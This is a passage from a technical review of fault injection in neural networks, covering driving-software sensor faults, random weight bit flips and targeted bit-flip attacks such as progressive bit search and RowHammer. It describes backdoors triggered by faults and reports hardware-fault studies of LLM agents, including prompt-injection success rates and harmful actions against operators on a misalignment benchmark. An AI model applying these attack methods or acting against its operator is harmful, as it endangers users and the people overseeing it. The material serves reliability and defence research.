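| Radar: vehicle ahead missing | 8.3% | 32.5% |
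| Steering-angle sensor | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Speed sensor | 8.0% | 6.2% |

The camera results are weak evidence about openpilot itself, because its vision software wasn't open source and the researchers substituted their own lane detector, which included a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. The 92.9% for rain was measured with that detector. The radar and car-sensor experiments did test openpilot's own control code.

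The researchers also injected faults into the lane positions that the detector reported. In the guided runs, 99.8% of these faults caused a hazard, compared with 35% (337 of 964) of the faults in the images. The detector tolerated many faulty images, and a test that bypasses the detector does not account for this protection.

Rubaiyat and colleagues provide only weak evidence for their conclusion that choosing when to inject a fault works better than random timing. Of the guided faults, 35.8% caused hazards, compared with 29.0% of the random ones. But about a third of the guided runs never produced a fault, and random timing caused more hazards per run (1,634 in total, against 1,316). The faults also differed in duration, since the random ones lasted until the end of the run and the guided ones stopped once the dangerous situation had passed.

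### Where DriveFI's 561 faults were

DriveFI, the tool in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, makes a better case for choosing the moment. The researchers tested it on driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. It calculates a safety margin:

margin = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop

A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. Simulating every possible fault would take too long, so DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software influence one another. The model predicts the car's movement just after the fault, and DriveFI uses this prediction to recalculate the margin.

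In one example, another vehicle changes lanes on a motorway and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer brake in time. With the original 20-metre margin, the same fault would have been far less dangerous.

The researchers defined 41 types of fault, each of which could occur at any of 2,400 moments in a scenario, giving 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all would take 615 days. DriveFI searched three such scenarios in under four hours and picked out 561 faults as critical. Simulating these took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard.

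By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. Some of these were bit flips in processor registers, which rarely reached the car's controls, so the comparison favours DriveFI. But the researchers also set the same variables to the same extreme values for a single frame at random moments, and this caused no hazards either. This is not surprising, because only 561 of the 295,200 possible faults, about one in 500, were critical.

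Of the 561 faults, 24% changed the throttle command, 18% changed the input to the controller that smooths the driving commands, and 15% changed the type of obstacle reported after the software had combined its sensor data. These three groups caused collisions. Smaller groups changed the lane type, throttle or steering and made the car leave its lane. All of these values arise after the software has processed the sensor data, so the faults belong with faults in operations rather than in input data.

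The published breakdown leaves about 38% of the faults unassigned. DriveFI could also change the car's measured position, speed and acceleration, so some of these may be faults in sensor readings. The 561 faults lasted only one frame each, while dirt on a lens or a misaligned camera can affect thousands of frames. The number is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't measure how dangerous bad sensor data is.

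### False perceptions

Nascimento and colleagues also inject faults after the sensors, into the information that the perception software sends to the control software. They call these false perceptions "hallucinations". A vehicle missing from that information affects the controller in the same way whether the cause is a dirty lens, a flipped bit or a badly trained network.

In their simulation, a car had to find a gap in cross traffic at a junction without traffic lights. They compared 9,661 runs with injected faults to 8,695 fault-free runs, with ordinary sensor noise in both groups. About one in a hundred fault-free runs ended in a collision. The odds of a collision rose about fivefold when vehicles went undetected or the car had a blind region, 2.5-fold when vehicles appeared at the wrong angle, and 2.2-fold when the car saw vehicles that weren't there. Delaying the information by 0.29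 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

Many runs in the injection group contained no hallucination. For lasting faults, the tool decided once per run whether the fault would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average across the five probabilities used, only about 18% of those runs had a fault. The reported odds therefore understate the effect of a lasting fault when one is present.

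This also casts doubt on the finding that the group with lasting faults came on average 1.73 metres closer to other vehicles than the fault-free group, whose average minimum distance was 8.62 metres. If 18% of the runs had caused the whole difference, each would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer, which is impossible. Something besides the hallucinations must have differed between the groups. The collision results seem more reliable because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of a fault, from no significant change at 1% to 8.5 times the fault-free odds at 50%.

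These results estimate how dangerous it is to miss a vehicle. Someone studying input faults still has to find out how often a particular sensor fault makes the software miss one.

### Dropped frames on real hardware

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) inject faults into sensor data. They run the driving software on a small Nvidia Jetson computer while a workstation simulates the road. This hardware-in-the-loop testing exposes timing problems that a pure simulation can miss. The tester can delay frames from the cameras, which deliver ten per second, or change a camera's recorded position and angle. A frame that arrives too late for the perception software counts as dropped. Separately, the setup can flip bits in processor registers.

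The table shows how often the car completed its manoeuvre at different rates of dropped frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

At a drop rate of 10%, each camera loses about one frame per second. The car still follows another vehicle well, but it fails to complete almost half of its overtaking manoeuvres. A test that covered only vehicle following would not have revealed the problem.

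These figures come from tests that engineers prepared by hand. FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests from a normal driving scenario and a description of the fault. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. Running the tests takes as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types would take 203 hours instead of 440.

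The generated tests ranked the three manoeuvres in the same order of difficulty, but they made the car look safer in its worst case, overtaking with 10% of frames dropped. In that case, they gave a success rate of 62.3% instead of 54.6%. It would therefore be wise to repeat the most critical tests by hand.

### Are input faults worth studying?

Breier and colleagues set input faults aside as "of little interest" because an attacker who is allowed to upload an image can alter it without a laser. Their laser required an opened chip and a positioning table with steps of 0.05 micrometres.

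The argument doesn't apply to accidents, though, because no attacker is choosing the easiest method when rain, dirt or loose cables corrupt inputs. Rubaiyat and colleagues cite Californian field data in which perception problems accounted for about 44% of autonomous-mode disengagements in self-driving cars. That figure covers the whole perception system, so it doesn't show how many of the problems began with bad sensor data, but it is a good reason to test for such problems.

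For an attacker, changing the input directly isn't always easier than injecting a fault. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, consider a network with a hidden backdoor that makes it misclassify any image containing a certain mark. Attackers usually put the mark on a real object and let the camera photograph it, but this is unreliable because the mark's size and position change with the conditions of the shot. Oyama and colleagues instead add the mark to the image data by injecting a fault into the MIPI link between sensor and computer. The attacker needs access to that link, and the network must already contain the backdoor.

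Some attacks corrupt input data without modifying the sensor's hardware or software. For example, *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) studies electromagnetic signals that alter a captured image. A study of a car or a security camera should therefore include input faults.

### Adversarial examples, corruption benchmarks and training data

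An attacker tunes an adversarial example to a particular network, while an ordinary input fault doesn't depend on the network. A network may tolerate heavy random noise but fail on a much smaller adversarial change, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. Khalid and colleagues found that a low-pass filter, which smooths out fine detail, can cancel a weak adversarial change, so a tester who inserts the altered image after the filter will overestimate the attack's effectiveness. Oyama and colleagues' attack falls between adversarial examples and ordinary faults because it uses a fault to insert a mark that the attacker has chosen.

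Common-corruption benchmarks are collections of test images with standard distortions, such as noise, blur and fog, at fixed strengths. They are a convenient source of realistic image faults and make it easy to compare networks. But they usually measure accuracy on separate still images, so they can't show what happens when a frame arrives late or when the next good frame corrects an error. Nascimento and colleagues point out that such tests also typically leave out the planning and control software. Rubaiyat and colleagues used similar distortions but traced the effects through to the car's movements, which makes theirs a fault-injection study.

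Faulty training data can leave a backdoor in the network, for instance if an attacker adds marked images with wrong labels. If a fault in the camera link later activates that backdoor, both the fault and the backdoor contribute to the wrong answer. To separate their effects, the tester should also run the marked images through a network trained on clean data. If that network classifies them correctly, the mark alone does not cause the error.

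### Protecting the input

The simplest protection is to check whether the data is plausible before using it. Software can reject a frame with an old timestamp, a speed outside the possible range, or a steering angle that changes faster than the wheels can turn. In Rubaiyat and colleagues' study, openpilot warned the driver when camera or radar data stopped arriving, but it often missed data that arrived with wrong values. In the guided runs, 402 of the 1,316 hazards (30.5%) occurred without any warning. When there was a warning, it came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the roughly 1.8 seconds drivers need to react.

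Plausibility checks also affect which faults a tester should inject. For some variables, Jha and colleagues limited the injected value to half or double the original, because the driving software might have detected anything more extreme as an error. Values just inside the accepted range are the most useful for testing such a check.

*Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (2024) covers attacks on the connection between sensor and computer, as well as malicious software on the computer. A common defence against tampering on the connection is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender calculates from the image and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation, and the tags won't match if someone has changed the image on the way. Malicious software on the receiving computer could skip this check, so the check itself needs protection.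 It also can't detect dirt on the lens or interference that alters the image before the sensor calculates the tag.

Redundant sensors help if the software uses one to correct another. Jha and colleagues credit the combination of camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for the resilience of the perception software they tested. Random processor faults made it misclassify an object in 0.02% of injections, but none of these errors reached the car's controls. Openpilot also measured the distance to the vehicle ahead with two sensors, a camera and radar, but its cruise control relied mainly on radar. Wrong camera distances therefore caused no hazards, but correct ones did not prevent collisions when the radar was wrong. Rain or snow can also make both sensors fail at once by obscuring the camera and creating false objects on the radar.

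Training a network on corrupted images with their correct labels can make it more tolerant of such faults. Real examples of electromagnetic interference are difficult to collect, so Zhang and colleagues simulate them. In a pilot study, training on adversarial images improved the robustness of the vision algorithms. This approach depends on how closely the simulated faults resemble real ones, and a network can't recover information it never receives, as when a frame is lost. Testers should also reserve some types of corruption for testing, because the network may have learned to handle only the faults it saw in training.

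## Injecting random faults into weights and biases

Weights and biases don't change while a trained network runs, which makes them easy to corrupt in a controlled way. The tester alters one stored number, leaves it altered for a whole set of test inputs, and then puts the original back. The procedure that Ruospo and colleagues give in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* goes roughly like this:

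1. Run the test set on the intact network and save every answer.
2. Choose a parameter at random, and a bit within it.
3. Save the parameter's value and flip the bit.
4. Run the whole test set again and compare each answer with the saved one.
5. Restore the saved value.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new fault.

If the original weight or bias isn't restored exactly, faults accumulate and later runs measure the combined effect of several. A second fault-free run at the end should give exactly the same answers as the first.

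Ruospo and colleagues call a fault unsafe if it changes the network's top predicted class or moves that class's confidence score by more than 5%. Some of their unsafe faults therefore leave the prediction unchanged, so a study that counts only changed predictions will report a lower rate of unsafe faults for the same network.

### How many faults to inject

Testing every bit of a large network takes too long, so Ruospo and colleagues inject a random sample of faults. They calculate its size as

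n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), and p is the expected share of faults that do harm. Since p isn't known beforehand, it is set to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, a layer with 153,600 possible faults needs 9,039 injections, and a layer with 205 million needs 9,604. The number hardly rises for larger layers.

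The margin of error accounts for the choice of faults but not the choice of test inputs. To make so many injections practical, the researchers used only 37 images for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and seven for YOLO, an object detector. One of the seven, a crowded picture of horses, was more sensitive to faults than the others, so a different set might have given a different result. A sample of 9,604 injections will also probably miss a serious failure that occurs only once in 100,000.

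It also matters whether the tester samples faults from the whole network or from each layer separately. One layer of this LeNet holds 98% of the weights, so a sample of 9,604 faults from the whole network would put only about seven in the first layer, which is convolutional. When Ruospo and colleagues sampled each layer separately, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones.

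### One flip, two flips or an error rate

Most studies flip a single bit per run. Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) corrects that fault before the network uses the weight, so *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, leaves out memory faults. Other researchers flip two bits in the same weight, which typical ECC can't correct.

Huang and colleagues tested one and two bit flips on Phi, a language model, using 13 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two. One simple reason to expect a difference is that, in a 16-bit weight, one random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, while two flips have a 1 in 8 chance.

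The case for injecting two-bit faults is weaker for ordinary server memory, whose error-correcting code typically corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. A two-bit fault there should usually trigger a reported error instead of leaving the network with a wrong weight. Undetected two-bit faults are more plausible in memory whose code corrects single flips but doesn't detect double ones, or in places the code doesn't cover. For ordinary server memory, two-bit results show how much damage an undetected wrong weight would do, but they are little help in estimating how often one occurs.

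The tester can also set a bit error rate, which is the share of all stored bits that flip. This suits memory running at low voltage, where many cells fail together. Converting the rate into a number of flips is useful because the same rate causes more flips in a larger network. A rate of 10⁻⁶ means 32 flips in a network with a million 32-bit weights, but 32,000 in one with a billion.

Ruospo and colleagues use stuck-at faults instead of bit flips. Since nothing rewrites a weight during inference, a stuck bit either matches the stored bit and changes nothing, or differs from it and acts as a lasting flip. If a campaign tests every bit stuck at 0 and stuck at 1, exactly half of its faults have no effect, so doubling its failure rate makes it comparable with a bit-flip rate.

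### Why a bias fault differs from a weight fault

A fault that changes a bias by δ shifts the neuron's sum by δ for every input. A fault that changes a weight by δ shifts the sum by δ times the number that the weight multiplies, so the same fault can have no effect on one input and a larger effect on another.

*Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* works out what this means in the output layer. Let the correct class have the score y_c and a rival class the score y_r. A fault in the rival's bias changes the answer only if

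δ > y_c − y_r

A fault in one of the rival's weights, which multiplies an activation h, changes the answer only if

δ > (y_c − y_r) / h

With scores of 7 and 3, the bias has to rise by more than 4. The weight has to rise by more than 0.4 if h is 10, and no finite rise is enough if h is 0.

The paper tests this on a network that computes one step of the AES encryption standard, with 8 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 256 outputs. The researchers tried every possible faulty value of every parameter and found 6,978 wrong outputs in 264 million cases. Of these, 6,810 came from faults in weights into the output layer, 147 from weights into the hidden layer, 21 from hidden biases and none from output biases.

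Faults in hidden biases cause far fewer wrong outputs in these figures than faults in weights, mainly because there are so few hidden biases. The network has 128 of them and 32,768 weights in its second layer, and the rates are similar, at 0.16 wrong outputs per bias and 0.21 per weight. A uniform draw over all the network's parameters would pick a bias only about once in 90 tries, so studying biases requires sampling them separately.

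### How much corruption networks tolerate

For a long time, researchers thought neural networks naturally tolerated wrong parameters. In one experiment, an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy with random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters.

To find how many faults networks can tolerate, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, flipped random bits in the weights of six networks for image and speech recognition and raised the rate of bit flips until accuracy fell. They also checked the method against a real chip, on which researchers had lowered the memory voltage until bits failed. The simulated classification error was within 12% of the measured error on average. This is good evidence that uniformly random flips can model low-voltage memory, although the comparison used one small, three-layer network.

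With 16-bit fixed-point weights (whole numbers with an implied binary point), the highest bit-flip rate that did not reduce accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16, a large image classifier, to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small digit classifier. These rates differ by a factor of 1,500, mostly because VGG16 is much larger. The number of flips each network tolerates differs by a factor of less than seven, with about 9 for VGG16 and about 58 for the small network.

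Reagen and colleagues also found large differences in fault tolerance within networks. In one image classifier, the tolerable fault rate in one part was 2,781 times the rate in another. At a fault rate of 10⁻³, the digit classifier had a mean error of 12.2% over 100 random fault patterns but a median of 6.8%, because a few bad patterns raised the mean.

### The top exponent bit

A year later, in *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied single-bit flips in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In the eight smallest networks, they tested every bit of every parameter. Testing VGG16 this way would have taken 942 days, so in the five largest networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

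In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Flips in the exponent bits caused the damage, especially flips in the top one. In the five networks where the researchers compared flip directions, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. The next few bits below the top exponent bit are already 1 in most trained weights, so flipping one only makes the weight smaller.

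Positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones, because ReLU turns huge negative sums into 0. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one network rose from 50% to 99%. In the first and last layers, negative weights were vulnerable even with ReLU. Vulnerability stayed almost the same when they doubled the width of the layers or trained with dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques that tend to keep weights small.

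These figures of 40% to 50% are the share of parameters with at least one harmful bit, not the failure rate for random faults. A vulnerable parameter may have only one such bit out of 32. For VGG16, where 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip has a 42.1% / 32, or about 1.3%, chance of doing serious damage. At that rate, it takes about 52 independent flips to have an even chance of at least one harmful one, while an attacker who can choose the bit needs far fewer.

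They also simulated RowHammer attacks that flip bits blindly, using records of real flips from 12 memory setups. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs per setup seriously damaged VGG16. The result depended heavily on the memory, with 24 successful runs on the most vulnerable setup and one on another. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, so crashes can't be relied on to reveal corrupted weights.

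### Are integers safe?

Hong and colleagues also converted a small digit classifier to 8-bit integers, and none of its 62,600 parameters was vulnerable to a single bit flip. Using int8 therefore appeared to solve the problem.

Later work on language models weakens that conclusion. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the int8 weights of OPT-125M, a language model with about 125 million parameters, at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or up to 300,000 flips per run. Most of the 500 runs stayed close to normal, but in 26 of them (5.2%) the model collapsed, with a perplexity above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers replayed individual flips from some of the collapsed runs and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. For a safety case, the share of collapsed runs is therefore more useful than the average result, which would have made this model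 look robust.

Later results also support the importance of exponent bits in floating point. Ruospo and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into a classifier and an object detector, and all the unsafe faults they found were in exponent bits. They warn against applying other results from one network to another, because even retraining the same network could change its reliability.

### Number formats on a real memory chip

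A physical disturbance may corrupt memory in a different pattern from the bit flips a tester specifies in software. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) tested number formats on a physical 4 MB memory chip without ECC. They stored a piece of a network on the chip, fired a single 300-volt, 160-nanosecond electromagnetic pulse from a coil just above it, and read the damaged weights back. They then ran the network with those weights on 4,096 images, using an undisturbed graphics card. Repeating this for four image classifiers in four formats produced 352 damaged models, each with one corrupted piece.

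The pulse changed about 6% to 8% of the bits in every format, but its effects differed greatly between formats. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-11, the largest of the four networks. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Format | Intact | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| int8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
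| int4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The integer formats did much better, except in the first piece, where every format collapsed. The smaller networks did worse than VGG-11. With int8 weights, ResNet-18 scored at most 6.4% wherever the pulse hit. VGG-11 has one large layer that takes up about 98 MB in int8, and Breier and colleagues calculate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. Much of the good result in the middle therefore depends on that layer's size. The format still matters, because FP32 failed even there.

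The FP32 result is weak evidence about the effect of single bit flips. A 4 MB piece holds about a million FP32 weights, and on average 1.27% of them became "not a number" (NaN) codes. The network therefore received roughly 13,000 NaNs at once, and a single NaN turns every sum it enters into NaN.

The explanation for int8 also has a problem. Breier and colleagues argue that a byte such as FF (in hexadecimal) merely sets an integer weight to its maximum, but in the signed encoding they describe, which runs from −128 to 127, FF stands for −1. The pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with FE, which stands for −2, so it turned many int8 weights into values near zero, a mild fault. Four FE bytes read as a single FP32 weight give about −1.7 × 10³⁸. Int8 weights might suffer more harm on a chip where the pulse left 127s instead.

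The faults also followed a pattern, with the same coil position corrupting the same addresses for days, mostly in the first half of the chip. A simulation that spreads bit flips evenly over the memory would not reproduce this pattern, even at the same error rate.

### A damaged model that runs an agent

A test of a classifier can end once it gives a wrong answer, but a language-model agent acts in steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, so it may notice a mistake or build on it. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* with 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, using three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. In more than 4,300 of the runs, they flipped two random bits in one random weight and left it corrupted until the run ended. The tools and the rest of the software stayed intact.

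On HomeBench, a set of smart-home commands, the accuracy of their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Most of the growth came from what the researchers call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. Across all three benchmarks, runs with storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. The typical faulty run therefore produced only slightly more tokens than a normal one, and a check for repeated tokens could prevent most of the increase.

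AgentDojo can show whether agents recover from faults because it allows several turns, whereas HomeBench allows only one. No agent recovered from a token storm on AgentDojo, because the benchmark stops a run when a turn contains no valid action. Agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. Some noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

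The rate of malformed calls was 2.3% for one model, 11.0% for another and 61.4% for the third, Qwen3.8-27B. These rates are harder to interpret because Rubey and colleagues give no fault-free rate for comparison, and it seems unlikely that one bad weight among 27 billion caused all of that last model's errors.

After some faults, the agent still wrote fluently and took validly formatted actions, but their content was wrong. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without a reason, and a third sent a warning to the wrong recipient. Checking only the output format would miss these errors.

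The researchers also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On average, faults hardly changed the success rate of these attacks, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% in Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6% to 3.0% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 51.3% to 49.7% in Granite4.1-30B.

One particular fault had a much larger effect. The researchers took a fault that had led to a successful injection and replayed it on all the AgentDojo samples. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 56.0% to 58.0%. In tasks that used the messaging service Slack, attack success rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. An operator who watched only task performance would have seen nothing wrong. Because the researchers picked this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

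A third benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, puts the agent in situations where it could act harmfully, for example against its own operator. With faults injected, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly in the other two models. The fault-free rates are all multiples of one eighteenth, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model, and a nine-point difference could easily be chance. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

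### Protecting stored parameters

ECC is the most direct protection against single bit flips, but it needs extra circuitry and power, which Ruospo and colleagues think may be too costly for cheap embedded devices. If the memory reports an error it couldn't correct, the software should reload the affected weights before it handles another request.

A checksum can find errors that ECC doesn't cover or can't correct. The software calculates a short number from each group of weights while the model is known to be good, stores it, and later repeats the calculation to see whether the result has changed. This works well for parameters because they shouldn't change. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, which keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks, slowed the network by about 1%, and used 5.6 KB of memory. HASHTAG, a similar method, uses cryptographic hashes.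 A checksum only detects the fault, so the system also needs a clean copy of the weights. The interval between checks limits how long a bad weight can stay in use.

Range limits prevent the most damaging bit flips in floating-point weights. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.2, the software can reject or reduce any weight far above that. This stops the jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not a change of sign to −0.5, which seldom does serious harm. The number format can also limit the size of a jump. Each extra integer bit in a fixed-point weight doubles the largest possible jump, and Reagen and colleagues found that one small network tolerated ten times the error rate after they removed bits it didn't need.

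Training can also keep parameters small. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* penalised large parameters when training an AES network, which made the network about 200 times less likely to give a wrong output under a fault. With the penalty, no fault in the network's biases or first-layer weights could cause an error.

If a corrupted weight gets past other protections, limiting the activations can contain the damage. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in AlexNet, an image classifier, with a version that caps activations at 6. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47.3% to 2.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.5% to 39.8%. They then set each layer's limit to its largest activation in normal use. This kept the full accuracy and left 5.3% of the parameters vulnerable in AlexNet and 12.1% in VGG16. The method doesn't protect the last layer, which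 has no ReLU, so the weights there still need ECC or a checksum.

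## Searching for the weight bits that do most damage

Random injection estimates how much harm an average fault does. If a network's parameters occupy N bits, and flipping bit i lowers accuracy by d(i), a random campaign estimates

average damage = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(N)) / N

An attacker cares about the worst case, the largest damage that any set of up to k bit flips can do. This can be much larger than the average damage from random flips. If one bit among 93 million ruins a network and all the others are harmless, a sample of 10,000 random flips has about a 1 in 9,300 chance of including that bit.

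There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, too many to test, so search methods take shortcuts. Most use the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's loss (a number for how wrong its answers are) changes when a parameter changes slightly. A shortcut can miss the most harmful combination, so the worst case is at least as bad as what the search finds. Finding 13 flips that ruin a network proves that 13 are enough, but a search that finds none may have missed them.

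### One bias, or a few parameters

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced two methods for choosing which parameters to change. One of these, the single bias attack, raises the bias of the output neuron for the attacker's chosen class. The increase must exceed the gap between that class's score and the winning score. Like any bias fault, it affects every input, so other answers may change too. Khalid and colleagues therefore consider this attack suitable only when the attacker doesn't need to stay unnoticed.

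A bias in a hidden layer gives the attacker less choice over the predicted class. As the bias grows in a ReLU network, every class score eventually changes in proportion to it, and the network predicts the class whose score rises fastest. The attacker has to find out which class this is.

The gradient descent attack aims at a single input x and a wanted label t. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters θ by a small step:

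θ ← θ − η × ∇L(x, t)

Here η is the step size and ∇L(x, t) is the gradient of the loss for the wanted label t. By the time the network outputs t, many parameters have changed a little. The method then undoes the smallest change, checks that the output is still t, and repeats until few changes remain. According to *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the attack searches layer by layer, and compressing the changes this way makes it stealthier.

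Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, measured how well it hides. The gradient method lowered overall accuracy by 3.86 percentage points on a set of handwritten digits and by 2.35 points on a set of small photographs. They then replaced the step-by-step compression with one optimisation problem:

minimise D(δ) + G(θ + δ)

The first term measures the size of the change δ, either by the number of changed parameters or by their overall magnitude. The second is a penalty that grows if a chosen image doesn't get the label the attacker wants or another image loses its correct label. This method reduced the accuracy loss to 0.8 and 1.0 points. It could also redirect several images at once, up to about ten in the networks tested.

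Both papers count the parameters an attack changes, but memory faults flip individual bits, and changing one parameter can take many flips. Changing a 32-bit bias from 0.5 to 5.3, for example, takes 19. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can set any parameter to any valid value, which is far more control than RowHammer gives. Their results show how small a harmful change can be, but not how easily an attacker could make it.

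### Progressive bit search

Rakin and others published a method in 2019 that searches for bits directly. Progressive bit search works on quantized weights, such as int8. It first converts the gradient for a weight w into a gradient for each of its bits:

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂w × ∂w/∂bᵢ

For a weight with scale s, the last factor is s × 2ⁱ, or −s × 128 for the top bit, which counts negatively in the usual signed encoding. High bits therefore tend to rank first. A bit's current value also matters, since a bit that is 1 can only become 0.

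For example, a weight might have a stored value of 5, a scale of 0.01 and a loss gradient of −0.3. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight from 0.05 to −1.23, so the predicted change in loss is −0.3 × −1.28 = +0.384. Flipping the next bit instead raises the weight by 0.64, which should lower the loss by 0.192, so only the first flip is useful to the attacker.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of test inputs and calculate the gradient for every bit.
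2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest predicted rise in loss, measure the actual loss and flip the bit back.
3. Keep the flip from the layer where the measured loss was highest.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until accuracy is low enough.

The measurement in step 2 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight by a large amount. The measurement also requires little compute. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers, so finding 13 bits takes roughly 260 trial flips.

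The best-known result of this search, cited in *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), is that flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in a quantized ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. In the 2019 experiments, 100 random flips in the same network lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. No single flip seriously harmed the int8 classifier that Hong and colleagues tested, but a few chosen flips can still reduce a network with integer weights to random guessing.

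*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) extends the search to networks with floating-point weights. Attackers have less need to search these networks, because nearly half of the parameters that Hong and colleagues tested had at least one bit that did serious damage when flipped.

### Sign flips and language models

By 2025, researchers could find harmful bits without gradients or test data. One method flips the signs of weights with large magnitudes. For example, the first layer of an image classifier might contain a small filter that detects horizontal edges. Reversing the sign of one large weight changes the filter greatly, and all later layers work with its distorted output.

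The same approach works on language models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, yet two sign flips in two different experts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 0%. Rahaman and colleagues also cite work in which fewer than ten flips made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fail.

These results are consistent with the random campaigns, in which a sign flip seldom did serious harm. Most weights are small, so reversing the sign of one changes little, and a random draw rarely picks one of the few that matter. Sign flips are awkward to protect against because range limits on the weights don't catch them.

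### Which bits can memory disturbance reach?

An attacker also needs a way to flip the bits that a search finds. The DRAM cells that RowHammer can flip have fixed positions, and each tends to flip in one direction. Lasers can change single bits in on-chip SRAM, but *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) found little work that uses them on DRAM, where large networks keep their weights.

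*DeepHammer* (2020) limits its search to bits that can be flipped in the victim's memory. It compares each candidate bit with a record of the cells that can flip, and skips the bit if the position or direction doesn't match. A tester can add the same check to make a worst-case study more realistic. Without it, the study measures the most damaging set of flips in the model file, which real memory chips may be unable to produce.

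In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use RowHammer to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They produced eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 but none on an RTX 3080 or an A100, possibly because those cards use different memory chips. The A100's built-in error correction may also have hidden some flips.

Four of the eight flips were tested on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, which averaged 71.26% accuracy beforehand. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit and lowered the average to 0.08% and 0.09%. The other two changed a bit in the fraction and left the average at 71.24%. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips hit the top exponent bit, so they did little damage.

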